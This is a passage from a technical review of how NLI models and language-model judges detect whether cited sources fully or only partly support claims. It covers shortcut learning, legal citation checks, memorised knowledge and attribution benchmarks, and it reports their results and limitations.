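They wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. For pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT always wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first.

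MultiNLI contains few examples of word overlap without entailment. Its training set has 2,158 pairs in which all the hypothesis's words come from the premise and the premise entails it, but only 261 in which the words match and the entailment fails. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI stayed about the same. But the improvement didn't always extend to sentence types left out of the extra training.

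The third shortcut matters most for checking citations. If a source reports that investigators hoped drug X reduces heart attacks, it contains the claim "drug X reduces heart attacks" word for word. A detector with this shortcut would judge the claim fully supported, even though the source reports only what the investigators hoped.

Suntwal and colleagues, whose relabelling of FEVER is described earlier, looked at a shortcut based on names and subjects. In their data, 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label, so a classifier could learn the label from the phrase. A model trained on FEVER scored 83.4% on FEVER but only 48.9% on the Fake News Challenge. The datasets are scored differently, so the drop is approximate. In many of the errors, the model gave most weight to nouns, often names.

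They addressed this with delexicalisation, replacing words with labels for their type. "Singapore Airlines" became "organization-c1" in both the claim and the evidence, so the labels still showed that both mentioned the same organisation, but not which one. This raised the score on the Fake News Challenge to 53.6% and lowered the score on FEVER by about a point. When the numbering was removed, so that every organisation became "organization", the Fake News Challenge score was 46.3%, and when the names were deleted it was 40.2%. A model trained on the Fake News Challenge and tested on FEVER gained more, rising by 10.6 points to 51.8% when the researchers also replaced ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. So a detector does need information about which names the claim and evidence share, but it makes mistakes when it bases its verdict on that overlap alone.

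### What has changed since 2019

Later models rely less on the hypothesis alone. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models without the premise after they had been trained on complete MultiNLI pairs. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored about 35%, the same as always choosing the most common label, while an older kind of network reached 45%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model might still use give-away words when it also has a premise.

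Training data may have become worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had three language models write new hypotheses using the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. A BERT classifier that read only the hypothesis was right for 86% to 96% of the machine-written pairs, compared with 72% for SNLI. A simpler classifier passed 60% using just ten words. The models' neutral hypotheses tended to add feelings, intentions or relationships, with words like "enjoying", "trying" and "friends". The three models date from 2023, but the finding is a reason for caution when training a detector on examples of overreach written by a language model.

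A shared topic also misleads current NLI models much less. Li and colleagues tested one on 4,567 pairs of a Wikipedia sentence and a short statement. It accepted 98.1% of the statements that expressed part of the sentence. It wrongly accepted 10.5% of statements from unrelated articles and 16.0% of statements from other sentences in the same document, so a shared topic raised the rate of false acceptance by only about half.

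Many of the remaining errors involved claims of the form "X is a …". For example, the model accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor" based on a sentence saying that "he" began an acting career in short films. Only the surrounding document identifies him, so a checker who had the whole document would probably accept the claim too.

### The right case and the wrong page

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. A database lookup can catch a case that doesn't exist, but not a real case that fails to support the point it is cited for. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models can catch this second kind of error.

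American legal citations suit such a test because they often name a page as well as a case. In "134 F.3d 1458, 1464", the case begins on page 1458 of volume 134, and page 1464 is the one that should support the point. Verma took citations from court opinions and legal briefs, kept those offered as direct support for a legal rule, and altered them in three ways:

- Easy: a case from an unrelated document replaces the cited one.
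- Medium: another case cited earlier in the same document replaces it. The briefs lacked the earlier paragraphs, so only the opinions have this version.
- Hard: the case stays the same and only the page number changes.

The judge received the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the full case if the citation named no page. It had to decide whether the citation was "on point" and explain why. There were fourteen configurations of thirteen models, because GPT-5.4 was run with and without extended reasoning.

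The table gives recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) as percentages. Recall is the share of altered citations that a model flagged, and FPR is the share of original citations that it flagged by mistake.

| Model | Opinions: easy | Opinions: medium | Opinions: hard | Opinions: FPR | Briefs: hard | Briefs: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 73.6 | 38.4 | 11.2 | 51.5 | 16.1 |
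| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8 | 76.3 | 42.0 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9 | 84.8 | 59.5 | 43.7 | 71.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.2 | 74.6 | 43.6 | 9.8 | 59.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
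| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.2 | 88.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 7.7 | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 74.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 11.9 | 82.7 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

In the opinions, every model caught more than 94% of the unrelated cases, but none caught more than 61% of the wrong pages. In the briefs, the models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower points, so that a wrong page stands out more, but did not test this. The figures for the briefs are less certain because they contain only 145 citations with a page number.

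A model can have high recall simply because it flags many citations, including good ones. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in the opinions but also flagged more than a third of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a good citation but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. Newer or larger models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did worse than GPT-5. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's recall on wrong pages rose by 11 points on the opinions and 18 on the briefs, and its false-positive rate fell slightly, but it still missed 40% of the wrong pages in the opinions.

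GPT-5's explanations give some idea of why it accepts citations to the wrong page. One passage quotes a case about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casinos for the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". The quote is on page 364, but the altered citation pointed to page 371, which describes competition among the city's casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a sentence about context that is not on that page. For roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated something it did not.

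Many of the passages quoted the case directly. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these, the quote was missing from the page 92% of the time. A simple text search would have caught the missing quotes, and Zhang and colleagues use a program for the equivalent step in their medical study.

### Telling the judge to check the page

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, with instructions to look for any quoted words on the page, to distinguish a shared topic from support for the specific claim, and to describe something as expressly stated only if the page contained it. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Here are the results on court opinions for six of the fourteen configurations, again in percent.

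| Model | Wrong pages caught: first prompt | Wrong pages caught: strict prompt | Good citations flagged: first prompt | Good citations flagged: strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 66.2 | 11.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 68.8 | 11.6 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 73.2 | 13.1 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 51.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 36.4 |
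| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 67.7 | 11.0 | 13.7 |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall without making them more selective. That seems too harsh. In thirteen of the fourteen configurations, recall on the opinions rose more than the false-positive rate. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose by 15 points while its false-positive rate rose by one. Looking for quotes doesn't fully explain the gain, since GPT-5's recall rose by 10.5 points on passages without quotes.

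False positives matter more than they appear to from the percentages, because most citations in a real document are probably good. If 5 citations out of 100 point to the wrong page, GPT-5 would catch about three with either prompt, but its false alarms would rise from 11 to 16.

The labels aren't perfect either. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each dataset without seeing the expected answers, and agreed with those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the altered pages may support the claim, so the models' true recall may be somewhat higher. The easy and medium versions also differ from the hard version in more than topic. They include citations without page numbers, for which the judge read a whole case.

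The main limit of this test is that a wrong page often gives no support at all. For example, the page on casino competition has no evidence about reading statements in context. The test therefore measures how often judges mistake a shared topic for support, but not how well they recognise a page that supports half of a claim. Such a page may be harder to reject because it also contains some real evidence, but that would need a separate test.

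### What the judge already knows

A shared topic may not explain all of GPT-5's errors. One altered citation gave the wrong page of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, a Supreme Court case on age discrimination. The case requires a worker to prove that age was the decisive cause of the employer's action. GPT-5 reported finding this rule on the cited page, but it appears a few pages earlier. The well-known opinion was probably in GPT-5's training data, and GPT-5 may have supplied the missing passage from memory.

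In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for this kind of error. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without a premise. They then paired the hypothesis with a premise whose verb they had replaced at random. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not.

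The random premises rarely entailed the hypothesis, but the models were about twice as likely to predict entailment if they had already labeled the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). About 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by chance, so the exact ratios are less certain.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the logic of each pair but replaced the names with either placeholders or random well-known names. With placeholders, for example, "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders and 55.3% with random well-known names. So some of its correct answers had depended on recognising the original names.

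The researchers also split the original pairs by whether a model's prior belief pointed to the right answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when its belief pointed to the right answer and 10.8 when it didn't. Placeholders narrowed the gap, with scores of 67.1 and 18.8. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

This is a serious problem for a detector of overreach because the claims an answer adds beyond its source tend to be plausible and are often true. If drug X were a real drug with a well-known trial on heart attacks, a judge might accept the heart attack claim from memory and attribute it to a source that measured only glucose. The answer and the verdict would then both rest on the same outside knowledge, with no support from the cited source.

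Later studies suggest that the problem persists, although they test slightly different tasks. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested language models that marked answers by comparing them with a reference answer. The models often failed when the reference was replaced with one that conflicted with the answer the model would have given. When the replacement matched that answer, accuracy was nearly the same as with the original reference, so the failures evidently came from the conflict and not from an inability to follow the marking procedure.

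Models will also give verdicts without any evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims using only its own knowledge, and it reached a verdict on about half of them. That is reasonable for a fact-checker, but a support detector should never report support when it is given no evidence.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) shows the reverse case. Judges decided whether claims in invented news reports were true, and their verdicts seemed to depend most on prior knowledge. They had none about invented people, though, and almost never accepted false claims about them without a report. After a single report, the model Gemini Flash accepted 93% of these claims. This would be too credulous for fact-checking, but it is the right behaviour for judging support.

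Many current prompts forbid the use of outside knowledge. The GPT-6 Astra prompt in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) does this, and it also defines a claim as unsupported if any important part is missing from the evidence or goes further than the evidence does. Newer models may follow such instructions better than 2023 models did, but the instruction alone doesn't show that the judge didn't use any outside knowledge. Showing that requires a test in which the judge's memory and the evidence give different answers.

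### Pairs that separate topic from support

Such a test can keep the claim fixed and change one element of the evidence. Take the familiar claim that drug X lowers fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes and reduces heart attacks, with two possible sources:

> In a 12-week trial of 80 adults with type 2 diabetes, drug X lowered fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL compared with placebo and reduced heart attacks.

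> In a 12-week trial of 80 adults with type 2 diabetes, drug X lowered fasting glucose by 15 mg/dL compared with placebo. A second trial will measure heart attacks.

The first source fully supports the claim, if one trial is enough for a general statement, and the second supports only the part about glucose. Both contain 16 of the claim's 18 words, so a detector that counts shared words gives them the same score. A classifier that looks only at the claim, or a judge that answers from memory, must also give the same verdict for both sources. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are correct, all three methods get no such pairs right, while random guessing between "fully supported" and "not fully supported" gets a quarter of them right on average.

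Embeddings would score the two sources slightly differently and might rank a pair correctly by luck. A test therefore needs many pairs and a single threshold for all of them. It also needs to vary the kind of element that is missing, because a detector that detects an absent result might still miss a change from "men" to "adults" or from "may reduce" to "reduces".

Some pairs should use true claims that were probably in the models' training data, and others should use invented drugs or people. A detector that does worse on the familiar claims is probably relying on memorized facts. The test should also include paraphrases like the one about the dummy pill, or a detector could do well by rejecting any claim with unfamiliar wording. People also have to check the altered sources, as they did in the deletion tests described earlier.

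## Benchmarks that test detectors on partial support

Most detector benchmarks are simpler than the matched pairs just described. They contain claims with their evidence and a correct label for each, and a detector's score is how often it gives the same label. Many have no label for partial support, so they can't measure how well detectors recognise it.

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels a claim attributable, extrapolatory (the source lacks the information to confirm it) or contradictory. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reduces the labels of seven earlier datasets to two. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) uses full, partial and no support. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAQA, a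 benchmark with four labels.

The table applies each scheme to three claims about drug X. The first is that the drug lowers glucose and reduces heart attacks. The second is only that it reduces heart attacks. The third is right about the trial but gives the fall in glucose as 25 mg/dL instead of 15.

| Scheme | Labels | Glucose and heart attacks | Heart attacks only | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
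| Yue and colleagues | Attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory | Extrapolatory | Extrapolatory | Contradictory |
| AttributionBench | Attributable, not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues | Full, partial, no support | Partial | None | Partial |
| CAQA | Supportive, partially supportive, contradictory, irrelevant | Partially supportive | Irrelevant | Contradictory |

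Only the last two schemes separate the first claim from the second. CAQA's "irrelevant" label applies here even though the source is about the same drug and disease, because the label covers any source with no facts that help to establish the answer.

### Middle labels that mix partial and no support

Yue and colleagues built two test sets for AttrScore, a family of detectors. For the first, they wrote questions in 12 subject areas, put them to Microsoft's AI search engine New Bing, and labelled 242 examples themselves. For the second, they generated about 4,000 examples from existing question-answering datasets. To make an extrapolatory example, they kept a correct answer and replaced its source with a retrieved page that didn't contain the answer. One answer says that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side, and its replacement source is about the Old English letter thorn. The generated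 examples therefore test whether a detector can recognize a source that gives no support, often one that shares words with the answer, rather than one that gives partial support.

Some of the New Bing examples do involve partial support. One answer says that in the early 1800s people believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhoea. The source, as the researchers quote it, describes a doctor who recommended a tomato blend for all three conditions, but gives no date. The correct label is "extrapolatory", but GPT-4 chose "attributable".

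The next table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines how often a detector is correct when it applies a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. The overall score is the percentage of all examples the detector labels correctly.

| Detector | New Bing: overall | New Bing: extrapolatory | Generated: overall | Generated: extrapolatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 85.1 | 89.6 | 55.6 | 61.5 |
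| ChatGPT, prompted | 55.0 | 53.3 | 43.2 | 52.7 |
| Flan-T5 (3B), trained | 75.2 | 80.0 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Vicuna (13B), trained | 72.1 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 78.6 |

GPT-4 scored 89.6 on the middle label, far above its 45.0 for contradictions. The middle label covers both partial support and no support, so GPT-4 could have reached that score mainly by recognising sources that give no support. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, and the researchers warn that this may have made GPT-4 look like a better judge than it is.

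AttributionBench has no label for partial support. The task is to decide whether the evidence fully supports a claim, so a partly supported claim should count as "not attributable". Half the examples in each test set have that label. The benchmark takes its 13,322 training examples and 3,296 test examples, along with the original annotators' judgements, from datasets that include AI search results, conversations and questions written by experts.

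GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the benchmark reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the labels) of 77.7 on the four datasets it was trained on and 81.9 on the other three. GPT-4, prompted to reason before answering, scored 73.3 and 78.9. On the experts' questions, no detector scored above 61.8, and guessing would have scored about 50.

The models have a strong tendency to accept claims, which the averages don't show. On one set of AI search results, GPT-4 without reasoning accepted about two-thirds of the claims that lacked full support and rejected only 7% of the supported ones. Training GPT-3.5 on the benchmark cut its wrong acceptances on the same set from about 61% to 13%, but raised its wrong rejections from 8% to 23%.

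Li, Yue and colleagues then examined 321 errors made by GPT-3.5 when prompted to reason, without the extra training. They attributed 66% to insensitivity to fine details, including names, dates, numbers, events and logical connections. In one case, GPT-3.5 accepted a claim that a man had been an important member of "the Party" but became a traitor. According to the evidence, he seemed to have been a Party leader who fell out of favour with the regime, which doesn't mean he betrayed anyone. When the model wrongly accepted a claim, it had overlooked a detail of the claim in 43% of cases and drawn a false connection in 41%.

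Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators could read the whole web page, while the model received only the passage they had copied from it. Some of these "errors" may therefore be correct verdicts on the shorter text. In one example, the annotators accepted that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002, but the copied passage contains only a hint of the year, so it was reasonable for the model to judge that the passage did not support the claim.

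### Partial cases from a knowledge graph

Hu and colleagues wanted far more partly supported examples than people could label by hand. They generated them from Freebase, a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Afghanistan – official language – Pashto". The result has 161,174 examples, of which 33,933 are partly supported. Each goes through four steps:

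1. A program takes a question from an existing dataset, along with its answer and the facts in the graph that lead to that answer.
2. It often makes the question harder by adding another fact.
3. It edits the facts. Leaving them alone gives a supportive case, and deleting some gives a partially supportive one. Replacing the answer gives a contradictory case. For an irrelevant case, the program substitutes other facts but keeps the subject.
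4. ChatGPT writes the remaining facts up as a short source, and turns the answer into a full sentence.

One question is about the official languages of the politician Mohammad Najibullah's country. The answer, Pashto and Dari, depends on the facts that Najibullah was president of Afghanistan and that these are the country's official languages. Deleting the first fact would leave a source that gives the languages but doesn't connect Najibullah with Afghanistan.

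The program records which fact it deleted, so nobody has to judge whether something is missing. It can also produce cases that need one fact, several independent facts or a chain of facts, which helps show where a detector starts to fail. GPT-4 scored 68.5 on questions that needed one fact and 45.1 on those that needed a chain.

| Detector on CAQA | Overall | Partially supportive (F1) |
|---|---|---|
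| Llama 3.1 (70B), prompted | 54.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 63.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4, with one example of each label | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o, with examples and splitting into sub-claims | 71.6 | 61.5 |
| Mistral (7B), trained on CAQA | 94.2 | 92.1 |

Detectors that weren't trained on the benchmark often labelled partly supported answers as supportive. Hu and colleagues think shared keywords caused these errors. Splitting the answer helped GPT-4o when the prompt included examples, but lowered its score for partial support from 44.5 to 38.7 when it didn't.

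Vicuna-13B, a small model trained on CAQA's generated cases, was much worse at recognising partial support in real answers. It scored 92.3 on CAQA's partial cases. The researchers also labelled 215 real answers from another benchmark by hand, including 58 with partial support, and the model scored 24 on the partial cases. Further training on about 800 examples from the same source as the real answers, labelled by GPT-4, raised this only to 36.

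The drop probably has several causes. CAQA's sources are mostly about 25 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while a cited web page can run to thousands of words. All its partial cases are missing a fact, and none involves overstating a finding's scope or strength, or presenting an association as a cause. The program also makes no partial cases from questions that depend on a single fact, because deleting that fact would leave nothing. A model could therefore learn that such questions never get the partial label, although real answers to them can be partly supported.

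In a further test, models trained on CAQA did poorly at judging the separate facts in an answer. People judged that the sources supported 58% of the facts in 200 partly supported answers. The figure was 84% for GPT-4 and 18% or 19% for the three trained models. These models could identify the class "partially supportive" in generated text, but they rejected most of the facts that the sources did support. They were trained on whole answers, which may explain their errors on single facts.

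Three of the researchers also checked a sample of CAQA's labels. Detectors scored about the same against the human labels as against the automatic ones (correlation 0.97). But the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed, so the check provides little evidence about difficult ones. They often disagreed about whether an answer was partly supported or irrelevant. They said that annotators who didn't know the subject tended to rely on shared keywords, much as detectors do.

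### Why no metric did best throughout

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues used real answers from a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues. Human annotators had labeled 12,681 pairs of statements and citations, finding full support in 6,616, partial support in 1,445 and none in 4,620.

The study compares nine metrics, or detectors that return a score. Five are entailment models. Two measure similarity. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and BARTScore estimates how probable the statement's wording is, given the source. The other two are prompts for GPT-3.5, one for a score from 0 to 1 and the other for one of three levels. Most of the metrics can process only 512 tokens, so the researchers split each page into chunks of up to 150 words.

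They ran three tests:

- Correlation: do scores rise with the level of support? Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their order.
- Classification: can the metric tell two levels apart? The measure is AUROC, on which guessing gives 50%.
- Retrieval: given many chunks, does the metric rank full support first, then partial, then none? The measure is nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

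The retrieval figures in the table are for the top five chunks. They come from a shorter version of the study, *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which left out GPT-3.5.

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (entailment) | 0.638 | 0.639 | 92.6% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 0.846 |
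| AlignScore (entailment) | 0.585 | 0.488 | 90.8% | 81.4% | 69.8% | 0.842 |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 0.565 | 0.444 | 85.0% | 78.7% | 61.8% | 0.772 |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 0.364 | 0.180 | 78.6% | 73.0% | 58.7% | 0.729 |
| FactCC (entailment) | 0.121 | 0.199 | 68.5% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 0.648 |
| BERTScore (similarity) | 0.542 | 0.227 | 91.6% | 75.9% | 78.7% | 0.865 |
| BARTScore (similarity) | 0.598 | 0.235 | 87.4% | 75.4% | 71.3% | 0.878 |
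| GPT-3.5, three levels | 0.101 | 0.181 | 57.8% | 52.8% | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-3.5, 0 to 1 | 0.023 | 0.057 | 54.8% | 54.1% | 51.6% | – |

A third correlation measure, Kendall's, puts the metrics in almost the same order as Spearman's. AutoAIS leads on correlation and on two of the three classification tasks, BERTScore is best at telling partial from no support, and BARTScore is best at ranking. AutoAIS's lead in rank correlation is uncertain, because the shorter version of the paper calculated the correlations differently and put SummaC-Conv ahead, by 0.444 to 0.407.

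The split probably arises because the two main kinds of metric respond to different things. An entailment model checks whether the source establishes the whole statement, so a partly supported claim fails. In one case, the statement was that love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership. The citation supported only the part about growth, and AutoAIS gave the statement a score of 0.0004. A score that low separates the statement from fully supported ones, but not from unsupported ones.

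The glucose half of the drug X answer raises the answer's score on a similarity metric, which helps distinguish partial support from none. But a short unsupported addition barely lowers an answer's score, so the metric is worse for distinguishing full support from partial.

Similarity metrics do well at ranking chunks because most chunks of a page are unrelated to the claim, and the first task is to find the few that are related. The researchers suggest that irrelevant text disrupts entailment models more than it disrupts similarity metrics. Neither kind of metric measures how much of a claim a passage supports.

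GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing, although GPT-4 had done well on New Bing's answers a year earlier. The scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The newest models tested on any of these four benchmarks date from 2024.

### Wrong labels and unstable rankings

A detector can also lose points because the benchmark is wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, one of them WiCE, and looked for bad labels. All the labels were "attributable" or "not attributable". Checking every example by hand would have taken too long, so they used models to choose which ones to inspect:

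1. Four language models judged each example and gave reasons. In 40% of cases, at least one disagreed with the human label.
2. Three language-model judges assessed the reasons for completeness, logic and soundness. Only 344 examples passed all three.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these, at about four minutes apiece, and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether the case was debatable.

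They concluded that 117 of the 344 examples had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. The model was clearly at fault in only the other 68. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the original 1,749 examples, and ambiguous cases made up 9.1%.

The most common kind of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the source (38%), as when a claim gives a person's full name and the source gives only part of it. Unclear wording accounted for 30%, and background knowledge, such as that H₂O is water, for 20%. Another 10% involved numbers, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000". Yue and colleagues described a similar case, in which the source gave an average salary of $132,147 and the answer gave $131,930. They counted this as a contradiction, while GPT-4 treated the figures as close enough. Such cases lie on the border between full and partial support, but annotators have to choose one label for them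 in a two-label benchmark.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of detectors. The table shows macro-F1 scores and ranks among the nine detectors compared.

| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
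| R1-Qwen2.5 (32B) | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 (70B) | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, appeared slightly better than OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with the original labels, but was four points behind with the corrected ones. Someone choosing a detector based on the original results could have picked the wrong one.

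The scores on ambiguous cases are surprisingly low, since guessing would give about 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets follow different conventions for such cases. The way the cases were selected must also have lowered the scores, because in every ambiguous case a strong language model's answer differed from the label, and similar models' answers will tend to differ from it too.

The same selection may have favoured large models in the corrected ranking. The researchers inspected only labels that a model had disputed, so they would have missed any error that the models shared with the original annotators. The ranking excludes the four models that chose the cases, but the others may reason in similar ways. Most corrections changed "not attributable" to "attributable", which helps detectors that accept claims more readily. Some changes in rank may therefore reflect a more lenient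 standard as well as better labels.

The researchers first removed about 42% of the examples because the claim was too unclear to verify alone, and another 3% because it nearly copied its source. The combined figure of about 16% comes from checking the examples that remained, so it isn't an error rate for fact-checking datasets in general.

### Small specialised checkers

A checker must use little compute if it runs on every sentence of every answer or scores millions of answers while another model trains, which is the argument for small models such as MiniCheck. Its 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 examples from the inference dataset ANLI and 21,000 written by a larger language model.

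Small checkers were the standard choice in 2024, but none was best on every dataset. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compared MiniCheck, AttrScore and TRUE (the entailment model that Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues call AutoAIS) on three sets of 200 examples. MiniCheck did best on questions about scientific papers, while TRUE did best on government reports and on Natural Questions, a set of search queries.

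By 2025, large models had a clear lead on difficult cases. Seo and colleagues put nine worked examples in the prompt, which improved all but one of the language models they tested and raised o1's score on the corrected labels from 85.4 to 88.7. MiniCheck scored 81.2. It was within about three points of o1 on most datasets but trailed by 10 points on HoVer's multi-article claims and by 16 on CoverBench, which includes claims about tables and other structured data.

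The researchers tried to close the gap by training a small model, ClearCheck. They generated its training data with a language model, which took a fact from a Wikipedia article, asked a question about it, answered the question from another article, and repeated the process to build a chain of facts. The language model then wrote a statement that depended on all of them. For unsupported examples, the researchers either removed some of the source articles or changed a detail of the statement. Removing articles creates partial support, as deleting facts does in CAQA, but ClearCheck's training data labels unsupported examples only as "not attributable" or "contradictory".

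Trained on this data and examples from ANLI, the 8-billion-parameter ClearCheck scored 83.8 overall. It outperformed MiniCheck on HoVer (81.0 to 74.9) and CoverBench (66.0 to 59.3), but was nine points behind o1 on CoverBench. Training on ANLI alone gave about the same results as MiniCheck, so most of the gain comes from the chains of facts.

### Tests from 2026

Newer benchmarks still define "partial" differently. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) labels an answer partially supported if it omits some of the content of a reference answer, even if everything it says is correct. The partial cases contain only the first half of the required information. An answer that reported only drug X's effect on glucose could get this label if the reference answer also mentioned side effects. This tests for omissions, so a judge could pass without detecting any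 claim that goes beyond the evidence. The supported answers also copy the reference word for word, so matching text would identify them.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) asks judges whether a source is relevant and, separately, whether it supports the claim. In its example, a claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim. This would catch a detector that accepts any source on the right subject. But both answers are yes or no, so the drug X answer and the claim about heart attacks alone would get the same result.

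*Peerify* has a label for partial support. On claims that can be settled from the manuscript itself, the best language models reached a macro-F1 of only 0.45 to 0.50 across four labels. Ordinary NLI models never exceeded 0.24, about what guessing would give if all four labels were equally common. They have no output for partial support, and they could read only 512 tokens, which often cut off most of the evidence. The language models tested included GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, which are small or older, so the strongest current models might do better.

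Current judges also differ from one another. In Zhang and colleagues' study of medical answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash's support verdicts agreed with GPT-5 mini's at a kappa of 0.79 and with Grok 4.3's at 0.65. A benchmark labelled by one of these judges would penalise the others for disagreeing with it, even when they were right.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked such automatic labels against human ones. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims without seeing the verdicts of VeriScore, a tool that splits answers into claims and checks them against web search results. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The deletion tests by Atanasova and colleagues showed the reverse, with warnings more reliable than approvals. With a different set of evidence, drawn from Wikipedia, the figures were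 76% and 78%. Whether a detector's approvals or its warnings are more reliable therefore depends on the detector and the evidence, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which.

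## Where judges draw the line

Many detectors return a score between 0 and 1, and the user has to decide how high a score counts as support. Suppose a detector gives 0.95 to the claim that drug X lowered glucose in the trial, 0.60 to the claim that it lowers glucose and reduces heart attacks, and 0.10 to the claim that it reduces heart attacks. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.95 accepts the first claim and rejects the last. The second claim, which is only partly supported, passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7.

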